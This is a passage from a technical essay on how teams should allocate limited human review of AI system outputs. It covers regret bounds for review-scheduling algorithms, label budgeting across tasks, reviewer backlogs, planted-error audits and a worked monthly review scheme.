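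In the simulation, OLBACID soon detected that videos were mostly harmful, which by its formula takes about 85 reviewed videos. Its advantage over the optimistic rule first grew as Lykouris and Weng lengthened the videos' lifetime, because each wrongly kept video did more harm. The advantage then shrank to zero, because the optimistic rule began to send videos for review too.

Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, OLBACID's average regret over T periods is at most

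w√(Kℓₘₐₓ) + Kℓₘₐₓ/√T + √K × ℓₘₐₓ^1.5/T + min[Kℓₘₐₓ/(η²T), K²ℓₘₐₓ²/T].

Here w is again the benchmark's window for postponing reviews, and η is the smallest distance between any type's average harm and zero, capped at 1. The first term is also the main term when error rates are known. The other terms come from having to learn the error rates, and they vanish as T grows.

The bound is of little use for the simulated platform. The text posts average exactly zero, so η is zero and the last term is 4,000 per period. Leaving every post to the AI system would lose less, about 3,400. As with BACID, the simulation is better evidence than the theorem, although the simulation assumes perfect reviewers and stable error rates.

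The label queue would not fix the class B mistake, because the team should release class B outputs by default at either error rate. A team needs optimistic estimates or random reviews to decide which classes to review, and it needs labels to decide what to do with the outputs it doesn't review. With many types, it also needs to share evidence between them. Lykouris and Weng do this with a linear model of the posts' features, so that a review of one type improves the estimates for similar ones.

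### How to divide a fixed number of checks

*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* studies a simpler problem with no queue. A firm has a fixed budget of human labels and wants accurate averages for many AI-assisted tasks. The firm estimates each average from the AI predictions and uses the labels to correct it. A task's *difficulty*, A, is the variance left in the human answers after subtracting the AI prediction times a fitted weight between 0 and 1.

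With n labels, the variance of the estimate is A/n. One more label reduces it by about A/n², so the paper ranks tasks by

(importance × A) ÷ (cost per label × n²).

If A were known, this ranking would make each task's label count proportional to √(importance × A ÷ cost). The paper's algorithm, TRD-UCB, learns A as it goes. After each label, it refits the weight for that task, recalculates the difficulty, adds a margin for uncertainty, and buys the next label for the task with the highest score. The loss from not knowing the difficulties shrinks almost in proportion to 1/B² as the budget B grows.

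When the AI score is uninformative and the error rate is p, A is p(1 − p). If two classes have equal importance and cost, one with a 5% error rate should get about three times as many checks as one with a 0.5% error rate, though the apparently safe class still gets some.

In a synthetic test with 2,000 labels, the weighted variance under TRD-UCB was 3.4% above the best possible, compared with 36.4% for an equal split. Across the synthetic tests, it matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer labels. The method was also tested on real data from a survey of more than 2,000 people, in which a language model predicted each person's answers to 68 questions from a profile. In that test, it needed at most 4.5% fewer labels than an equal split.

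The smaller saving is not surprising, because label counts depend on the square roots of the difficulties. Although the difficulties ranged from 0.024 to 0.239, the best split is only moderately uneven. A rough calculation from their spread suggests that even knowing the difficulties perfectly would have saved only about 9%. In constructed scenarios where importance, cost and difficulty all varied, TRD-UCB's error was up to 40% lower than with an equal split. Review teams often face large differences in stakes and review times, so their gains may be larger than those in the survey. A team whose classes are similar loses little by splitting its checks equally.

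### When the checks have to wait

Checks also use reviewer time, and a check still in the queue provides no evidence. Ao and colleagues simulated this with four versions of an AI service that succeed 70%, 65%, 55% and 50% of the time. The judge's scores wrongly rank the 65% version first. Human auditors check a random share of the outputs in order of arrival. Checking a success takes one unit of time, and checking a failure takes five.

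The simulation stops when one version is, with 95% confidence, within five percentage points of the best, or after 20,000 outputs. The table shows seven of the twelve conditions. Its utilisation figures follow from the arrival rates and checking times.

| Outputs per unit of time | Auditors | Share checked | Utilisation | Runs that reached a decision | Checks still waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
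| 0.6 | 1 | 40% | 62% | 183 of 200 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 70% | 109% | 199 of 200 | 832 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 100% | 156% | 133 of 200 | 6,593 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 40% | 114% | 165 of 200 | 821 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 70% | 200% | 16 of 200 | 6,976 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 100% | 286% | 0 of 200 | 13,005 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 100% | 143% | 169 of 200 | 5,177 |

Checking more outputs helped until the backlog became severe. With one auditor and the slower flow, checking 70% did better than checking 40%, even though it slightly overloaded the auditor. With the faster flow, checking everything never led to a decision. In all twelve conditions, every run that reached a decision chose a version within five points of the best.

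Slow checks can also bias the results. Failures take five times as long to check here, so the first results contain too many successes. Ao and colleagues avoid this by using a result only after all earlier results for the same version have arrived. A review team that calculates its error rate from finished reviews can avoid the same bias by waiting until it has finished the whole batch.

### What it takes to learn an index from data

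A team could try to learn the Whittle index itself. Akbarzadeh and Mahajan (2022), in *On learning Whittle index policy for restless bandits with scalable regret*, give an algorithm for this. It starts with a probability distribution over possible transition probabilities, draws one set at random, computes the indices and follows them for an episode. It then updates the distribution and draws again. The method has five main requirements:

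- The decision-maker sees the state of every arm in every period, including arms left alone.
- It knows the reward in each state.
- The arms change independently of one another.
- Every set of transition probabilities that it considers possible gives indexable arms.
- The influence of the starting state fades quickly under all of them.

When m of n arms can be served at once, one learning algorithm's regret over T periods grows at most in proportion to n²√T, or to nm√T if only served arms earn rewards. The bound for a general-purpose learning algorithm would grow exponentially with n. In simulations with 10 to 80 arms over 5,000 periods, the first algorithm's regret was about a tenth of an existing learning method's. The simulated arms had ten visible states, and the first algorithm was given one of each arm's two sets of transition probabilities in advance.

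Review does not meet the first requirement, because nobody knows whether an unreviewed output is wrong. Most outputs also go out of use before a team could learn anything about them individually. A more practical approach is to group outputs into classes and estimate each factor of μqp(c/δ + L), the index for an unchanging output. The team can estimate the error probability p from random audits, the catch rate q from planted errors, the review speed μ from review logs, and the expiry rate δ from records of when outputs go out of use. Estimates of the harm rate c and the final loss L have to come from complaints and incidents. If the team underestimates a class's error rate tenfold, the index for that class is ten times too low.

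### A scheme for a working team

The next table gives example costs for one reviewer who works 160 hours a month. Ordinary reviews take two minutes and mandatory ones take ten.

| Part | Amount per month | Reviewer time | Share of the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | 124 in each of three unreviewed classes | 12.4 hours | 8% |
| Planted errors | 96 | 3.2 hours | 2% |
| Logged review times | Every review | Almost none | 0% |
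| Recalibrated scores | Uses the audits | None | 0% |
| Mandatory reviews | 100 | 16.7 hours | 10% |

**Random audits.** The team picks outputs at random as they arrive and records the probability that each would be picked. Lykouris and Weng object to reserving fixed reviewer hours for labelling, because fixed hours can't adjust to changes in posting and may go to waste. The team can instead leave audits done only for learning until a quiet hour. It must still finish every audit it picks, or busy periods will be missing from the sample. If a class is exactly at the threshold, as class C is, the team already reviews a random share of its outputs and needs no extra audits for that class.

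Planting known errors among the outputs sent to reviewers gives an estimate of the share of errors they catch. With 96 planted errors and a true catch rate of 80%, the estimate will usually be within eight percentage points. The time reviewers spend on planted errors prevents no losses. The estimate applies only to errors like the planted ones, and planting errors often may make reviewers more alert than usual. Audit results need correcting for the catch rate. If reviewers find errors in 4% of audited outputs and catch 80% of errors, the true error rate is 5%.

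Software can log review times by recording when each review starts and ends. The formula for the average wait uses both the mean review time and the mean squared review time, which is harder to estimate. If review times follow an exponential distribution, about 100 reviews are enough to estimate the mean to within 20%, but estimating the mean square that closely takes about 480.

**Recalibrated scores.** The team recalibrates the AI system's error scores by grouping audited outputs into score bands and comparing each band's predicted and actual error rates, using the weights described earlier. Ao and colleagues show that scores recalibrated this way don't bias later estimates, provided the team finalizes each output's score before deciding whether to audit it. Ten bands with 124 audits each would take 41 hours, so a small team should use fewer bands and concentrate on those near the threshold.

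**Mandatory reviews.** Some losses are too large or too uncertain to price. If an error costs $1 million and a review costs $3, the threshold is 0.0003%. The team would need about a million reviews without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is lower. It should review every output that risks such a loss, or block the outputs it has no time to review. In the three-class example without waiting costs, each minute of mandatory review displaces $1.50 of work on class C. Beyond 36 minutes an hour, it displaces work on class B, and the price rises to $2.50 a minute. Errors in a mandatory class may be very rare, and reviewers easily miss rare errors, so some of the planted errors should go there.

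The number of audits need not grow with the team. With four reviewers, the same number would take 2% of their time instead of 8%. The team does need more planted errors if it wants to measure a separate catch rate for each reviewer. A team with only one reviewer can spread the audits over several months, but a mistake like the one about class B would then last longer.
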